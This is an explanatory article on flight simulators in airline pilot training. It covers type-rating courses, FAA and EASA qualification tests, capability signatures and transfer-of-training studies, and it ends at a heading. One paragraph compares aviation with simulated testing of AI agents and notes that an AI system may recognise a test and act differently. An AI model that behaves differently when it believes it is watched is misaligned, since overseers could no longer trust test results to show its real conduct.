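# Flight simulators in pilot training, their safety record, and what they show about testing AI in simulation

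## What flight simulators are and how pilots are trained and licensed in them

A flight simulator is a machine on the ground that reproduces an aircraft's cockpit and how the aircraft responds to its pilots. Airlines use simulators to train and test their crews, and manufacturers use them to try out designs. Regulators call any approved ground device for training or testing pilots a flight simulation training device (FSTD). The simplest are procedures trainers, which are little more than panels and switches. The most elaborate is the full flight simulator, a complete cockpit replica with an outside view and a moving base, which regulators grade from A to D, with D the highest. An experienced airline pilot can qualify on a new aircraft type entirely in a higher-graded full flight simulator, so the pilot's first flight in the real aircraft may carry passengers.

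### Learning a new airliner

To fly an airliner such as the Airbus A320, a pilot needs a type rating, an entry on the licence for that model or family of aircraft. Simaero's *Airbus A320 Type Rating Training Course*, an outline from a commercial training company, describes one such course under European rules. The pilot spends 17 days on theory, with a written exam and some practice in simpler devices. The pilot then has eight four-hour sessions in a full flight simulator and one more for the skill test, which is the licensing examination. The course takes about 35 days, including rest days.

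Trainees work in pairs. One is the pilot flying, and the other, the pilot monitoring, runs the checklists and watches for errors. Practical work often begins in a fixed-base device, which has the cockpit but no motion. Jazeera Airways, a Kuwaiti airline, sets out its first such session in a form titled *A320 Bridging Course APT / FBS Session 1*. The two trainees start parked at the gate and try the knobs, thrust levers, engine master switches, flaps, ground spoilers and outside lights. They then go through the displays, prepare the cockpit with ground power connected, and page through the flight computer's menus, though they aren't yet expected to understand the systems behind them.

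Sessions in a full flight simulator cover normal flying and failures, and prepare pilots for a check, which is an examination of their flying. The eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations, lists what a check currently includes. The pilot must handle an engine failure just after V1, the speed beyond which the crew must continue the take-off. The pilot also flies an instrument approach on one engine, lands with half the engines out, breaks off a landing about 50 feet above the runway, makes steep turns at 45 degrees of bank and recovers from the first signs of a stall. The examiner adds as many emergencies as seem necessary, including fire, smoke and loss of cabin pressure. A pilot who fails a manoeuvre may get extra training on the spot and try again. One who still fails cannot fly for the airline until passing a new check.

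Courses differ in length. Air France offers a seven-week A320 course with 33.5 hours in a full flight simulator. Pan Am Academy's *Airline Training* describes a US course with 64 hours of ground school, 12 to 18 hours of simulator training and a three-hour practical test.

After passing the skill test, a European pilot normally still has to fly the real aircraft. Airbus' *Type Rating* describes this next step, base training, in which the pilot practises take-offs and landings beside an instructor. On the Air France course, the pilot does seven touch-and-goes, landings followed immediately by another take-off. Zero flight time training replaces base training with another simulator session.

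"Zero" in the name refers to hours in the new type, and the pilot must already have flown other airliners. *FCL.720.A Experience requirements and prerequisites*, from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, requires 1,500 hours or 250 flights on large multi-pilot aircraft if the course uses a Level C simulator. If it uses a more advanced Level D simulator, the requirement falls to 500 hours or 100 flights. A beginner training for a first airliner meets neither threshold and has to do base training.

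UK CAA's *ORO.FC.220 Operator conversion training and checking*, the British version of the European rule, requires the zero-flight-time pilot to make six take-offs and landings in a simulator within 21 days of the skill test, with an instructor in the other seat. The pilot then begins line flying (ordinary airline operations) under supervision. An instructor must again sit in the other seat for the first four take-offs and landings in the aircraft. The supervised period ends with a line check, an examination on a normal flight.

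US airlines can do all of a pilot's flight training and checking in a Level C or D simulator, apart from the supervised line experience, the line check and an inspection of the parked aeroplane. For the supervised line experience, a pilot new to jets flies at least 25 hours under a check pilot, over at least four flights. An inspector from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, watches a new captain on at least one of those flights. Captains and co-pilots must then reach 100 hours on the aircraft type within 120 days of their test.

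Some restrictions remain after the supervised flying ends. Until a first officer has 100 hours on the type, a captain who is not a check pilot must make the take-offs and landings in poor visibility, on a wet or snowy runway, in a crosswind above 15 knots or when wind shear (a sudden change of wind) is reported nearby. An instructor can simulate any of these conditions in a good simulator, but the FAA does not accept that practice as enough for a new first officer to handle them with passengers aboard.

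Pilots return to the simulator throughout their flying careers. A US captain takes a proficiency check every 12 months, with either another check or a simulator course in between, so that the gap is never more than six months. Some airlines run an approved alternative. United Airlines' centre in Denver has 86 training devices, and every United pilot returns there every nine months, according to Halldale's *Inside the World’s Largest Airline Training Center*, a trade-press report of October 2026. On one visit the pilots demonstrate set manoeuvres, and on the next they fly something close to a complete real flight.

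### The parts of a full flight simulator, and its uses

*FCL.010 Definitions* (2014), part of European licensing law, defines a full flight simulator as a replica of the flight deck with software that represents the aircraft on the ground and in the air, a visual system and a motion system. The simulator also has an instructor's station.

The cockpit copies one specific aircraft type, down to the forces the pilot feels in the controls. Software called the flight model calculates how the aircraft moves. Many times a second, it uses the control positions, engine thrust, weight and state of the air to calculate the forces and turning moments on the aircraft. Lift, for instance, is ½ρV²SC, where ρ is air density, V is airspeed, S is wing area and C is a coefficient that the software looks up for the wing's current angle to the airflow and the flap setting. The flight model then calculates the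 accelerations, and from those the new speed, attitude and position, which drive the instruments, the picture and the motion.

FAA's *AC 121-14C* (1980), an early circular on approving simulators, asks for the coefficients to come from flight manuals, inspection reports or flight-test recordings. For an aircraft that has not flown yet, it accepts predicted data, to be replaced as soon as real data exist. Even a well-tested aircraft has gaps in its data, where the simulator gives an informed estimate of how the aircraft behaves. For example, nobody has flight-tested an airliner on every kind of icy runway. FAA's *Advanced Simulation* (1980) explains that programmers start from measured stopping distances on a dry runway and use other data to build a "representative" icy one.

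The motion system is usually a platform on six hydraulic or electric legs. The legs have limited travel, so the platform cannot keep accelerating in one direction. It gives a push at the start of a movement, then returns to the centre too slowly for the pilot to notice. To simulate a longer acceleration, it tilts the cabin so that the pilot feels gravity as acceleration. When the FAA drew up its 1980 rules, it said it would not accept a better visual system in place of motion, reasoning that visuals cannot supply that first push.

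The timing of cues matters as much as their strength. Under the same rules, the motion, picture and instruments in the more advanced simulators had to respond no earlier than the real aeroplane would and no more than 150 milliseconds later. After a disturbance, the picture could not shift before the simulator moved. Cues that come late or in the wrong order are false, and pilots learn from them as well as from accurate ones.

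The instructor uses a station behind the pilots to set the weather, trigger failures, and move the aircraft back to the start of an approach for another try. The FAA set minimum experience and yearly training requirements for instructors, remarking that the most sophisticated simulator "can be of little value" without a well-trained instructor.

A simulator can be used to train pilots, to check them, or to test an aircraft design. In training, the instructor can stop, explain and repeat, and a crash does no harm. In a check, the examiner judges the pilot against a standard and assumes the simulator is accurate. If it isn't, the examiner may pass someone who would fail in the air. When a manufacturer tests a design, pilots fly the simulator so that engineers can see how a crew copes with the aircraft. These tests often take place before the aircraft has flown, so the flight model is based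 at least partly on predictions. The result also depends on whether the pilots in the trial behave as ordinary crews will.

### From the Link Trainer to the 1980 rule

Edwin Link, the son of an organ manufacturer in Binghamton, New York, built his first trainer in 1929. Organ bellows pitched and rolled a wooden fuselage as the pilot moved the controls. Pilots used it to learn instrument flying, which requires no view outside. The US Army Air Corps ordered six trainers in 1934, after twelve of its pilots had died in 78 days carrying the mail, often in weather that required flying on instruments alone. More than half a million American pilots eventually trained on Link's machines.

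Airlines first received official credit for simulator time in 1954, when US carriers gained permission to use a simulator for all but four of the manoeuvres in a proficiency check. Visual attachments, which reached the market in the late 1960s, let pilots practise an engine failure on take-off or a visual approach in a simulator. In December 1973 the FAA allowed enough additional training in visual simulators to cut the flying needed for an airline transport pilot certificate to about an hour and a half. In 1978 it let pilots use an approved simulator for the landings they must make regularly to stay current.

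Until 1980, simulators supplemented training in the aircraft. That year, according to FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), a new appendix to the airline rules let simulators replace some or all of the required training and checking in the aircraft, depending on their level. This Advanced Simulation Plan had three phases, each including the requirements of the one before.

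| Phase | What the simulator had to have | What pilots could do in it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Realistic behaviour close to and on the runway; three-axis motion; a picture no more than 300 milliseconds behind the aeroplane | Landings to stay current; night take-offs and landings; the landings in a proficiency check |
| II | Six-axis motion or better; wind shear, wet and icy runways; measured control feel; dusk and night scenes | Change to another aeroplane of the same group; promotion to captain for experienced first officers |
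| III | Stall and high-speed buffet; daylight scenes; thunderstorms; scenes that cause landing illusions | All other flight training and checking, with the exceptions below |

Even under Phase III, pilots still needed a real aircraft for the line check, the supervised line experience and the work done while parked. As an interim measure, the FAA let airlines give Phase II training in a Phase I simulator for three and a half years if they committed to an upgrade. In exchange, each new captain had to fly 25 hours and make five landings under supervision.

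The FAA wanted the plan because simulators would save fuel, by its estimate more than 73 million gallons a year at full use, and end crashes on training flights. Its main safety argument was that pilots could practise abnormal situations in a simulator. Training in real aircraft had to avoid danger, so it consisted of set manoeuvres in good weather. Accident records suggested that crews usually crashed because they handled an abnormal situation badly, and seldom because they could not fly a manoeuvre.

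There was less evidence that simulators could replace the aircraft. Of the 28 parties who commented in time, 24 strongly favoured the plan and four opposed it. One objector said the FAA had not shown that more simulator use would maintain safety. The FAA cited two operational studies with less advanced simulators and the astronauts who had landed on the Moon without having flown the craft before. It also noted that the objector had supplied no data, which put the burden of proof on them. The Moon landings are a weak precedent, because the Apollo commanders also practised in a free-flying training vehicle. The step was defensible because it was staged, with experienced pilots first and supervised flights at the end.

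Another commenter feared complacency because everyone in a simulator knows it cannot crash. The FAA answered that fear is not what makes pilots fly well, and that self-esteem and the presence of an employer or inspector can put more pressure on a pilot than the aircraft does. It also cited the supervised line flights.

### Fidelity, transfer and line-oriented training

Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces a given feature of the aircraft or its surroundings. A device can have high fidelity in its switches and low fidelity in its motion. Transfer of training is the effect of practice in one setting, such as a simulator, on performance in another, such as the aircraft. Negative training is training that makes people perform worse in real operations than they would have with no training. A simulator in which the aircraft stops too easily on ice could cause this by teaching pilots to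 brake late.

Engineers can measure fidelity by comparing a simulator's recorded response with the aircraft's. Transfer is harder to measure because someone has to observe the pilots after training. In its 1980 circular, the FAA links the two without defining either, describing its engineering tolerances as the maximum that will "ensure satisfactory transfer of learning". This is an assumption about pilots that cannot be confirmed by matching the simulator's response to the aircraft's.

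The assumption is weakest at the edge of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft is meant to fly. Test pilots gather plenty of data inside the envelope but little beyond it, where a fully stalled or overturned airliner would be. US airlines must still give pilots "extended envelope" training, normally in a simulator of Level C or higher.

High fidelity is also of limited use if the exercise is artificial. A pilot who knows an engine failure is coming practises responding to it but not noticing it. Line-oriented flight training (LOFT) is meant to provide that missing practice by having the crew fly a whole trip, with the paperwork, radio calls and quiet stretches of a normal flight. The 1980 plan required a course of at least four hours per crew, with at least two flights typical of the airline's routes, one entirely normal from pushback to arrival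 and one with faults or emergencies. The current US rule keeps that format and also requires that pilots have the chance to show how they manage workload and monitor each other.

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) similarly use simulated tests to help decide whether a system is ready for deployment, which is its use for real work. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or an email account. In a simulated test, the tools, people or surroundings that the system deals with are imitations. The comparison with aviation is useful because aviation has relied for decades on inferring real performance from simulated performance, and has records of where that inference held and where it failed. A pilot always knows that the simulator is a simulator, but an AI system may or may not recognise a test, or may mistake real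 work for one, and it may act differently as a result. Researchers call a system's judgement that it is being tested, whether right or wrong, evaluation awareness.

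## How a simulator is shown to match the aircraft

Before pilots can use a simulator for licence training, a regulator must qualify it by confirming that the individual machine meets the standard for stated training uses. That decision once depended largely on one person's opinion. According to *Validation of Aircraft Flight Simulators* (National Academies Press), the manufacturer's chief pilot or a pilot chosen by the FAA would fly the simulator and judge how well the controls, instruments, sound, picture and motion recreated the aircraft. Pilots still make this judgment, but engineers now also measure the simulator against the aircraft in a long list of tests. The FAA's *14 CFR Part 60* (2016) sets out the American procedure, and European regulators follow much the same steps.

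### Flight data and the flight model

Engineers first need validation data, which is the flight-test, ground-test or engineering data they will compare the simulator against. In a flight test, the crew flies each manoeuvre to a written plan and records the pilot's control inputs, the weather, the aircraft's weight and balance, the flap setting and anything else an engineer would need to repeat the manoeuvre in the simulator. The data supplier may alter the recordings only to correct known calibration errors, and must explain each correction. The FAA has rejected data from inexperienced suppliers who labelled recordings wrongly or left the starting conditions unclear.

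Some of the data used to check a simulator does not come from flights. A document called the validation data roadmap lists the source for every test. EASA's *Draft Certification Specifications for Flight Simulation Training Devices (CS-FSTD)* (2025) includes a sample page covering 19 tests of an airliner's performance. Six use flight tests, ten use the manufacturer's engineering simulation, and three list both. The engineering simulation is the mathematical model behind much of the manufacturer's design and certification work, so a match in those ten tests shows that one simulation agrees with another. EASA's general policy is to use flight data, and authorities can audit a manufacturer's simulation before they accept it as a supplement. Where simulation data replaces a flight recording, confidence in the test depends in large part on that audit.

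Engineers also use flight recordings to build the flight model. They work backwards from the recorded motion to the aerodynamic coefficients that would produce it, a technique known as parameter identification. They then test the software in stages, according to National Academies Press, starting with single pieces of code and moving on to groups of related pieces, such as all the engine code. For the aerodynamics, they sweep the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) from −180 to +180 degrees and look for wrong values or sudden jumps. Airliners have not flown at most of these angles, so the sweep can confirm there that the software reproduces its data tables, but not that the tables are right.

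Engineers next test the complete model in motion. If the simulated aircraft pitches up too slowly, the fault could lie in the flight-control software or in the aerodynamic model, and engineers cannot tell which from the final motion alone. They therefore test each part separately, using recordings from a real flight in place of the other. They feed the control software the recorded pilot inputs, pitch rate and acceleration, and check that it moves the control surfaces as the aircraft did. Then they feed the recorded surface positions into the aerodynamic model and check the resulting motion.

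A pilot flies the simulator only after this, and the pilot's complaints usually lead to more adjustments. Most complaints arise because the motion and visual systems cannot fully reproduce what a pilot feels and sees, so engineers adjust those systems rather than the flight model.

### One test worked through

The company that operates the simulator collects the evidence in a qualification test guide. For each test, the guide gives the starting conditions, procedure and tolerances, and plots the aircraft data and the simulator's result so that an inspector can compare them. If the company ran the tests at the factory, it must repeat at least a third of them where the training will take place.

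One of the tests in Part 60 is a normal take-off. The operator needs two recordings from the real aircraft, one near maximum take-off weight and one at a light weight with the centre of gravity towards the tail. Each runs from brake release to at least 61 metres (200 feet) above the ground. A computer sets up the same weight, wind and flap setting in the simulator, feeds in the test pilot's control movements and records what happens. The simulator passes if, for each quantity *x* and at each moment *t*,

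|*x*(simulator, *t*) − *x*(aircraft, *t*)| ≤ tolerance

The tolerances are 3 knots of airspeed, 1.5 degrees of pitch, 1.5 degrees of angle of attack and 6 metres (20 feet) of height. Suppose that shortly after lift-off the real aircraft was flying at 150 knots, 30 metres up, with its nose 14 degrees above the horizon and an angle of attack of 9 degrees. At the same moment the simulator must show:

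| Quantity | Aircraft (invented figures) | Simulator must be between |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 150 knots | 147 and 153 knots |
| Pitch | 14° | 12.5° and 15.5° |
| Angle of attack | 9° | 7.5° and 10.5° |
| Height | 30 m | 24 and 36 m |

An error that passes one of these limits can fail another. In still air with the wings level, pitch equals angle of attack plus the angle of climb. A model with too little lift could show the right pitch while climbing too shallowly, but its angle of attack would then be too large. Together, the tolerances on pitch and angle of attack would still allow an error of up to 3 degrees in the angle of climb. But at 150 knots, that is an error of about 4 metres per second in the rate of climb, so the height error would reach its limit in a second and a half.

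If air loads on the aircraft's control surfaces push back on the pilot's controls, the test also requires the force on the control column to match within about 5 pounds or 10 per cent, whichever is looser.

Level C and D simulators must be able to run such tests automatically, so that the inputs are identical each time. A pilot must also be able to fly every test by hand.

The comparison leaves room for judgement. If the two traces cannot be made to agree throughout a manoeuvre, the operator may justify the difference by comparing other related quantities. If a problem arises with a test during an evaluation, the inspectors may repeat the test or the operator may amend the guide. Some tests are also less strict than the take-off test. Below 40 knots in a crosswind take-off, the rudder and heading need only follow the correct trend. For stopping on a wet runway, the reference can be a calculation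 instead of a measurement, and the simulator's stopping distance may differ from it by up to 61 metres or 10 per cent.

The FAA says it allows tolerances because both the mathematical models and the reference data are often inexact. It also forbids operators to use a model that is correct only at the test points. This ban is necessary because the list of tests is public, so a programmer could in principle tune the software to pass every test while leaving it wrong between the test points.

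### The fly-out, the certificate and later evaluations

A pilot then flies the simulator through ordinary and emergency tasks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026) calls this a fly-out and defines it as a simulated flight by a suitably qualified pilot during the function and subjective tests. The pilot checks that the controls, instruments and systems work, that each training task is convincing, and that the simulator can run for the length of a normal session. For some features this is the only check. Under EASA's draft, evaluators judge the simulated weather, navigation aids and airports subjectively, without numerical tolerances.

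The inspector need not have flown the aircraft type recently. When a commenter asked for such a requirement, EASA (2026) replied that the inspector's job is to evaluate the device, and that the operating company supplies a pilot with a valid rating to help. The person who best knows how the aircraft handles may therefore work for the company that needs the certificate. Recorded tests are valuable partly for this reason, since a regulator can examine them without relying on anyone's memory of the aircraft.

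If the evaluation succeeds, the FAA issues a statement of qualification that lists the tasks for which the simulator is good enough. A simulator might qualify at a high level but not for wind-shear training or circling approaches, for example, because nobody tested it for them. An airline needs separate approval to use the simulator in its training programme.

A simulator must keep passing inspections to stay qualified. In the United States, the operator inspects it four times a year, and the FAA normally inspects it every 12 months, or up to every 36 months if the operator's quality system justifies it. During an FAA visit of about four hours, inspectors spend roughly a third of the time on 8 to 15 tests from the guide and the rest flying a sample of tasks. They may also arrive unannounced and watch a training session. In Europe, operators spread the measured tests over the year in at least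 four roughly equal parts. Under the new European guidance, inspectors will sort faults into those that may harm training or checking and those that probably won't.

The aircraft can also change, so its simulator may need updating. A US operator that learns of new data on the aircraft's behaviour must tell the FAA within 10 days and, within 45 days, say when it will update the simulator or why it won't. A simulator that qualified before 31 May 2016 can generally continue to be assessed by the tests it first passed rather than newer ones, so two simulators qualified at the same level may have met different requirements.

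Later evaluations sometimes compare the simulator with its own earlier results. Where suitable aircraft data are missing for a lower-fidelity device, EASA's draft lets experienced staff adjust the device's behaviour by judgement and record the result at the first evaluation. Inspectors then use this "footprint" as the reference. A match years later shows that the device has not drifted, but provides no new evidence that the original judgement was right.

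### From letters to capability signatures

The levels A to D rate the simulator as a whole. Under Part 60, Levels A and B need motion in at least three axes and an outside view 45 degrees wide for each pilot. A Level A simulator cannot qualify for taxiing or a normal take-off. A Level B simulator can qualify for both, within limits, and adds bumps, buffets and the visual cues a pilot needs to judge the rate of descent near the ground.

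Level C is a much bigger step, requiring six-axis motion, a continuous view at least 176 degrees wide, daylight scenes, storms, snow-covered runways, and control forces that match recordings from the aircraft. Level D adds the aircraft's characteristic vibrations, and sounds that match recordings from the real flight deck in loudness and frequency. A simulator that fails only the Level D sound tests can qualify at Level C.

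A single letter, however, cannot show that a cheaper device without motion has an excellent copy of the aircraft's systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/781, adopted on 8 April 2026, introduces a capability signature that rates 14 features separately. It applies from 30 April 2028, and the existing European standards remain in force until then. The idea comes from Doc 9625, a manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, which recommends qualifying devices by feature and fidelity level. According to EASA's *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)*, EASA is the first in the world to implement elements of the manual's approach. EASA issued the technical standard for the signatures, CS-FSTD Issue 1, in July 2026 alongside its *ED Decision 2026/006/R* (2026).

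Each feature receives one of four ratings. For features that describe the aircraft itself, EASA's draft uses *specific* when the device reproduces one type and variant, and engineers have compared it with data for that variant. A *representative* device reproduces the type, though some data may come from another variant. A *generic* one behaves like a class or group of aircraft. *None* means that the feature is absent or unavailable for training. For sound, vibration, motion and the picture, the ratings run from the most realistic cues down to only the essential ones.

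The regulation includes a table for converting the old categories into signatures. These are its entries for aeroplanes, with a Level 2 flight training device as the example of a fixed device:

| Feature | Fixed device (FTD 2) | Level B equivalent | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight deck layout | Specific | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| Control forces and hardware | Representative | Representative | Specific | Specific |
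| Control system operation | Specific | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| Aircraft systems | Specific | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| Handling on the ground | None | Representative | Specific | Specific |
| Handling close to the ground | Generic | Representative | Specific | Specific |
| Handling away from the ground | Generic | Representative | Specific | Specific |
| Sound | Generic | Generic | **Representative** | Specific |
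| Vibration | None | Representative | **Representative** | Specific |
| Motion | None | Representative | Specific | Specific |
| Outside view | None | Generic | **Representative** | Specific |
| Navigation | Specific | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| Atmosphere and weather | None | Generic | Specific | Specific |
| Airports and terrain | None | Generic | Specific | Specific |

Level C falls short of Level D only in sound, vibration and the outside view. The American rules set the same general requirements for the outside view at both levels, so the letters mean slightly different things in Europe and the United States. The fixed device has the right cockpit and systems, but no outside view, motion, vibration, weather, terrain or ground handling. A trainee can use it to learn where every switch is and how the hydraulics fail, but not to practise a visual landing.

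Many existing simulators can receive a new "assigned" signature, converted from their old level without a fresh evaluation. National authorities and EASA have until 30 October 2029 to replace the old certificates.

### Fit for which training?

Training schools can use the signature to design courses by an optional method called task to tool. A school starts with a task, works out the fidelity it requires, and picks a device whose signature is high enough, instead of starting with a simulator and deciding how many hours to spend in it. AFM.aero's *EASA’s 2028 FSTD Rules Create New Course-Design Options for ATOs* (2026) explains that the new guidance sets separate requirements for training and for training to proficiency. A pilot might start learning a task on a simpler device but must complete it on one that meets the proficiency requirement.

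Much of the work in handling a hydraulic failure is reading displays, running checklists and operating switches, and a fixed device with specific aircraft systems looks well suited to it. The fixed device in the table lacks the outside view, wind and accurate runway handling needed for a crosswind landing. In tests and checks for airliners, the regulation requires that wind shear and a landing with a jammed stabiliser (the horizontal surface at the tail) take place in a full flight simulator and never in the aeroplane.

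Under the existing guidance, a type-rating course for an airliner includes at least 32 hours in simulation devices, normally with at least 16 in a full flight simulator. A school using task to tool will be able to go below 16 if it maps each task to the fidelity required and documents its choice of device. A fixed minimum protects trainees even if the school misjudges what a task requires, so without one the quality of the course depends more on the school's mapping.

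The regulation defines verification as ensuring that a device meets its technical requirements, and validation as assessing its capabilities for training, testing and checking. The take-off test above is therefore verification, even though the recordings it uses are called validation data. Deciding whether the same simulator is suitable for teaching crosswind landings to a new first officer is validation. A device can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, a fixed trainer can meet its specification but be useless for teaching a visual landing.

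Neither definition requires anyone to check how trainees later perform in the aircraft. A regulator can verify a simulator precisely and list its capabilities accurately, and still have only expert judgement to support the claim that a pilot needs a specific rather than a representative picture to learn a given task.

The verification evidence is strong within its range. Where a test crew has measured the aircraft, tests show that the simulator responds to the same inputs in nearly the same way, and repeated checks show that it still does. There is also good reason to expect agreement between the measured points, because the model obeys the laws of motion and an aircraft's behaviour usually changes smoothly with speed and weight. That reasoning is weaker near a stall, where airflow can separate from the wing abruptly, and it gives little support beyond the range of the data. The FAA's *Flight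 Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016) therefore set separate standards for full stalls and upsets. For upset training, the operator must now state where the data come from. It must also confirm that a recovery stays within the range those data cover or, if it goes further, within what the standard calls "the realm of confidence in the simulation accuracy", a limit that again depends on judgement.

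None of these tests can show that training works. When the FAA created Part 60 in 2006, one commenter wanted statistics proving that simulator training had reduced accidents. The agency replied that the rule only set requirements for qualifying simulators and did not oblige anyone to use them. This described the rule fairly but did not answer the commenter's point, because the FAA also let airlines do nearly all their training in qualified simulators.

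### How much training needs a full flight simulator?

The industry's case for using full flight simulators less is mainly about money. In Halldale Group's *The $20 Million Question*, a trade-press interview from September 2026, Patrick Davis of the training company Acron Aviation says a new one costs $10 million for a narrow-bodied aircraft and up to $25 million for a wide-bodied one. Davis argues that much of pilot training does not need all that technology, and that moving even five sessions to simpler devices would cut the cost of a course. Many trainees pay for their own training, so cheaper courses would open the profession to people from poorer families and give airlines more candidates. Acron makes both full flight simulators and cheaper devices, so it could profit from sales of either.

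In an earlier proposal, EASA also argued that rating devices by feature would improve training, by showing course designers more clearly what each device can do and by allowing training credit for new technology. The 2026 framework has provisions for touchscreen cockpits and for extended reality, in which a headset supplies some or all of the view. But a device with a signature can be used in place of one of the old types and levels only if it has physical controls that the pilot can touch.

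Davis is cautious about going too far, saying that full flight simulators will remain essential and that the industry "fought hard to get to the safety standard where it is". The existing arrangement has a long operating history, whereas schools cannot use the new method until 2028. Two practical objections are that authorities outside Europe may not accept the same signatures, and that a school that rents simulators will have to track changes to each one, because a change could make the device unsuitable for a task already in the course.

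The technical disagreement is narrower than you might expect from the price difference. Nobody in this debate proposes teaching landings without an outside view, and few would insist on a moving platform for learning the flight computer's menus. The disagreement is about flying tasks for which a fixed device could have an excellent picture and an accurate flight model but no motion. To settle the question, researchers have to train pilots with and without motion and compare how they fly afterwards.

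## Experiments on whether simulator practice carries over to the aircraft

In a transfer experiment, one group of trainees practises in a simulator as well as the aircraft, while a control group trains only in the aircraft. Examiners then test both groups in the aircraft. If the simulator group flies better, or reaches the same standard after fewer hours in the air, the practice has transferred. To study a single feature such as motion, researchers train both groups in a simulator but switch the feature on for only one.

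### Hours of flying saved

The usual measure of the benefit is the transfer effectiveness ratio:

ratio = (control group's aircraft hours − simulator group's aircraft hours) ÷ simulator hours

A ratio of 1 means an hour in the simulator replaced an hour in the air. The ratio can exceed 1, because a student in a simulator spends no time taxiing or flying out to the practice area. A ratio below zero means the simulator group needed more flying than the control group.

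In *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) measured the ratio for beginners at the University of Illinois. They gave students 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a Link GAT-1, a ground trainer for light-aircraft pilots, alongside lessons in a Piper Cherokee, a small single-engined aeroplane. They randomly assigned students to groups and instructors. Instructors chose what to practise in the trainer and when, and put students forward for the final flight test as soon as they seemed ready.

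| Trainer hours | Average aircraft hours to pass | Aircraft hours saved | Ratio over all trainer hours | Ratio over the added hours only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.42 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

For the three-hour group the ratio is (45.42 − 40.26) ÷ 3 = 1.72, so each trainer hour saved about an hour and three-quarters of flying. For the eleven-hour group it falls to (45.42 − 37.93) ÷ 11 = 0.68. Going from seven trainer hours to eleven saved only 0.69 of a flying hour in total, or about ten minutes per extra trainer hour, which is even less than that average.

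With an instructor, an hour in the trainer cost $16 and an hour in the Cherokee cost $22, so another trainer hour paid for itself only if it saved at least 0.73 hours of flying (16/22). Povenmire and Roscoe used a curve through their results to put the break-even point between the fourth and fifth trainer hours. Three trainer hours cost $48 and saved about $114 of flying, whereas eleven cost $176 and saved about $165. The break-even point depends heavily on the aircraft. If flying costs ten times as much per hour as the simulator, practice is worth the money until another hour of it saves less than six minutes of flying.

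The exact ratios are uncertain because the averages cover only students who passed, 13 of 14 in the three-hour group but 10 of 17 in the eleven-hour group. Chance would produce differences in pass rates like these about half the time. But if the students who failed were mostly slow learners, leaving them out made the longer courses look better than they were, and the value of extra hours fell faster than the table suggests.

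Povenmire and Roscoe also estimated when each student's scores on regular flight checks reached the passing standard. The average savings were similar, at 4.59, 6.22 and 7.19 hours. But individual students varied so much that chance could easily explain the differences between groups (p = 0.29, compared with 0.0014 for hours to the final test).

A transfer ratio also depends on how instructors teach with the device. In 1969, when the same model of trainer was new, 11 hours in it saved 11 hours of flying, compared with 7.2 hours in the later experiment, measured by a similar standard. This difference could also be due to chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that instructors had lost their enthusiasm for machines that kept breaking down. The instructors preferred to fly in fine autumn weather, and students often got much of their trainer time after most of their lessons in the air.

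### Military pilots and later beginners

In a 1992 meta-analysis, Hays, Jacobs, Prince and Salas statistically combined the results of separate military experiments. According to Chief Learning Officer's *Simulation-Based Training*, a trade-magazine overview, they reviewed 247 articles and reports and found 26 experiments with enough data, 19 of them on jet pilots. In more than 90 per cent of the jet comparisons, training in both simulator and aircraft produced better results than training in the aircraft alone.

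This is good evidence that the benefit is real, but a count of favourable comparisons doesn't show how large it is. And if trainees had simulator sessions on top of the same amount of flying, they may have done better because they practised more. The transfer effectiveness ratio deals with this by measuring the hours trainees need to reach a fixed standard.

Rantanen and Talleur, in *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*, reviewed 19 studies spanning 56 years and found it hard to draw unambiguous conclusions about how best to use simulators. *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature* (Neal, Fussell and Hampton, 2020) describes a 1998 military review by Carretta and Dunlap, who found that in some studies performance improved for about 25 simulated missions and then levelled off, which fits the diminishing returns in Illinois.

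Cheap devices can also help beginners. Ortiz (1994), in *Effectiveness of PC-Based Flight Simulation*, found that trainees who had practised on a personal computer flew a Cessna significantly better than a control group. *Transfer of Training from Flight Training Devices to Flight for Ab-Initio Pilots* describes an 18-month trial of a course with 60 per cent of the training in a ground device and 40 per cent in an aeroplane. Students had to master each task in the device before trying it in the air, and most of the tasks examined showed significant transfer.

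*Evaluating the Impact of Virtual Reality-Integrated Flight Training Compared to Traditional Methods* (Gu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more recent comparison. It uses the records of 580 private-pilot students at a US university, 159 from before the university introduced virtual reality (VR) headsets and 421 from after. The later students began with four weekly sessions, each including two hours of VR practice in flying, making radio calls and inspecting the aircraft.

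The VR students averaged 99.6 flight hours, compared with 116.0 for the earlier students. The difference is about 0.6 times the typical spread within the groups. This ratio is called the effect size, *d*, and 0.6 is usually considered a medium effect. About 65 per cent of each group passed the flight test at the first attempt.

If eight hours of VR saved 16.4 hours of flying, each hour of VR saved about two in the aircraft, a better ratio than even the first three hours on the Link trainer. But VR probably doesn't account for the whole saving. The VR students also received 27 more hours of spoken instruction. The earlier group trained during the pandemic, between late 2020 and mid-2021, and the researchers could not control for weather, instructors or the availability of aircraft. The result is encouraging for the redesigned course as a whole, but shows little about how much VR contributed.

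When examiners use a simulator for a check, the result should also predict how the pilot would do in the aircraft. Neal and colleagues summarise a 2004 experiment in which 75 pilots, in three groups of 25, took an instrument-flying check on a desktop trainer, in a fixed device or in an aeroplane. All then took a second check in the aeroplane. The researchers found no significant difference between the devices and the aeroplane, but a pilot's first result did not predict the second. So even for ordinary instrument flying, one check may be a poor guide to how a pilot will do on the next.

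### Why many experiments never reach the aircraft

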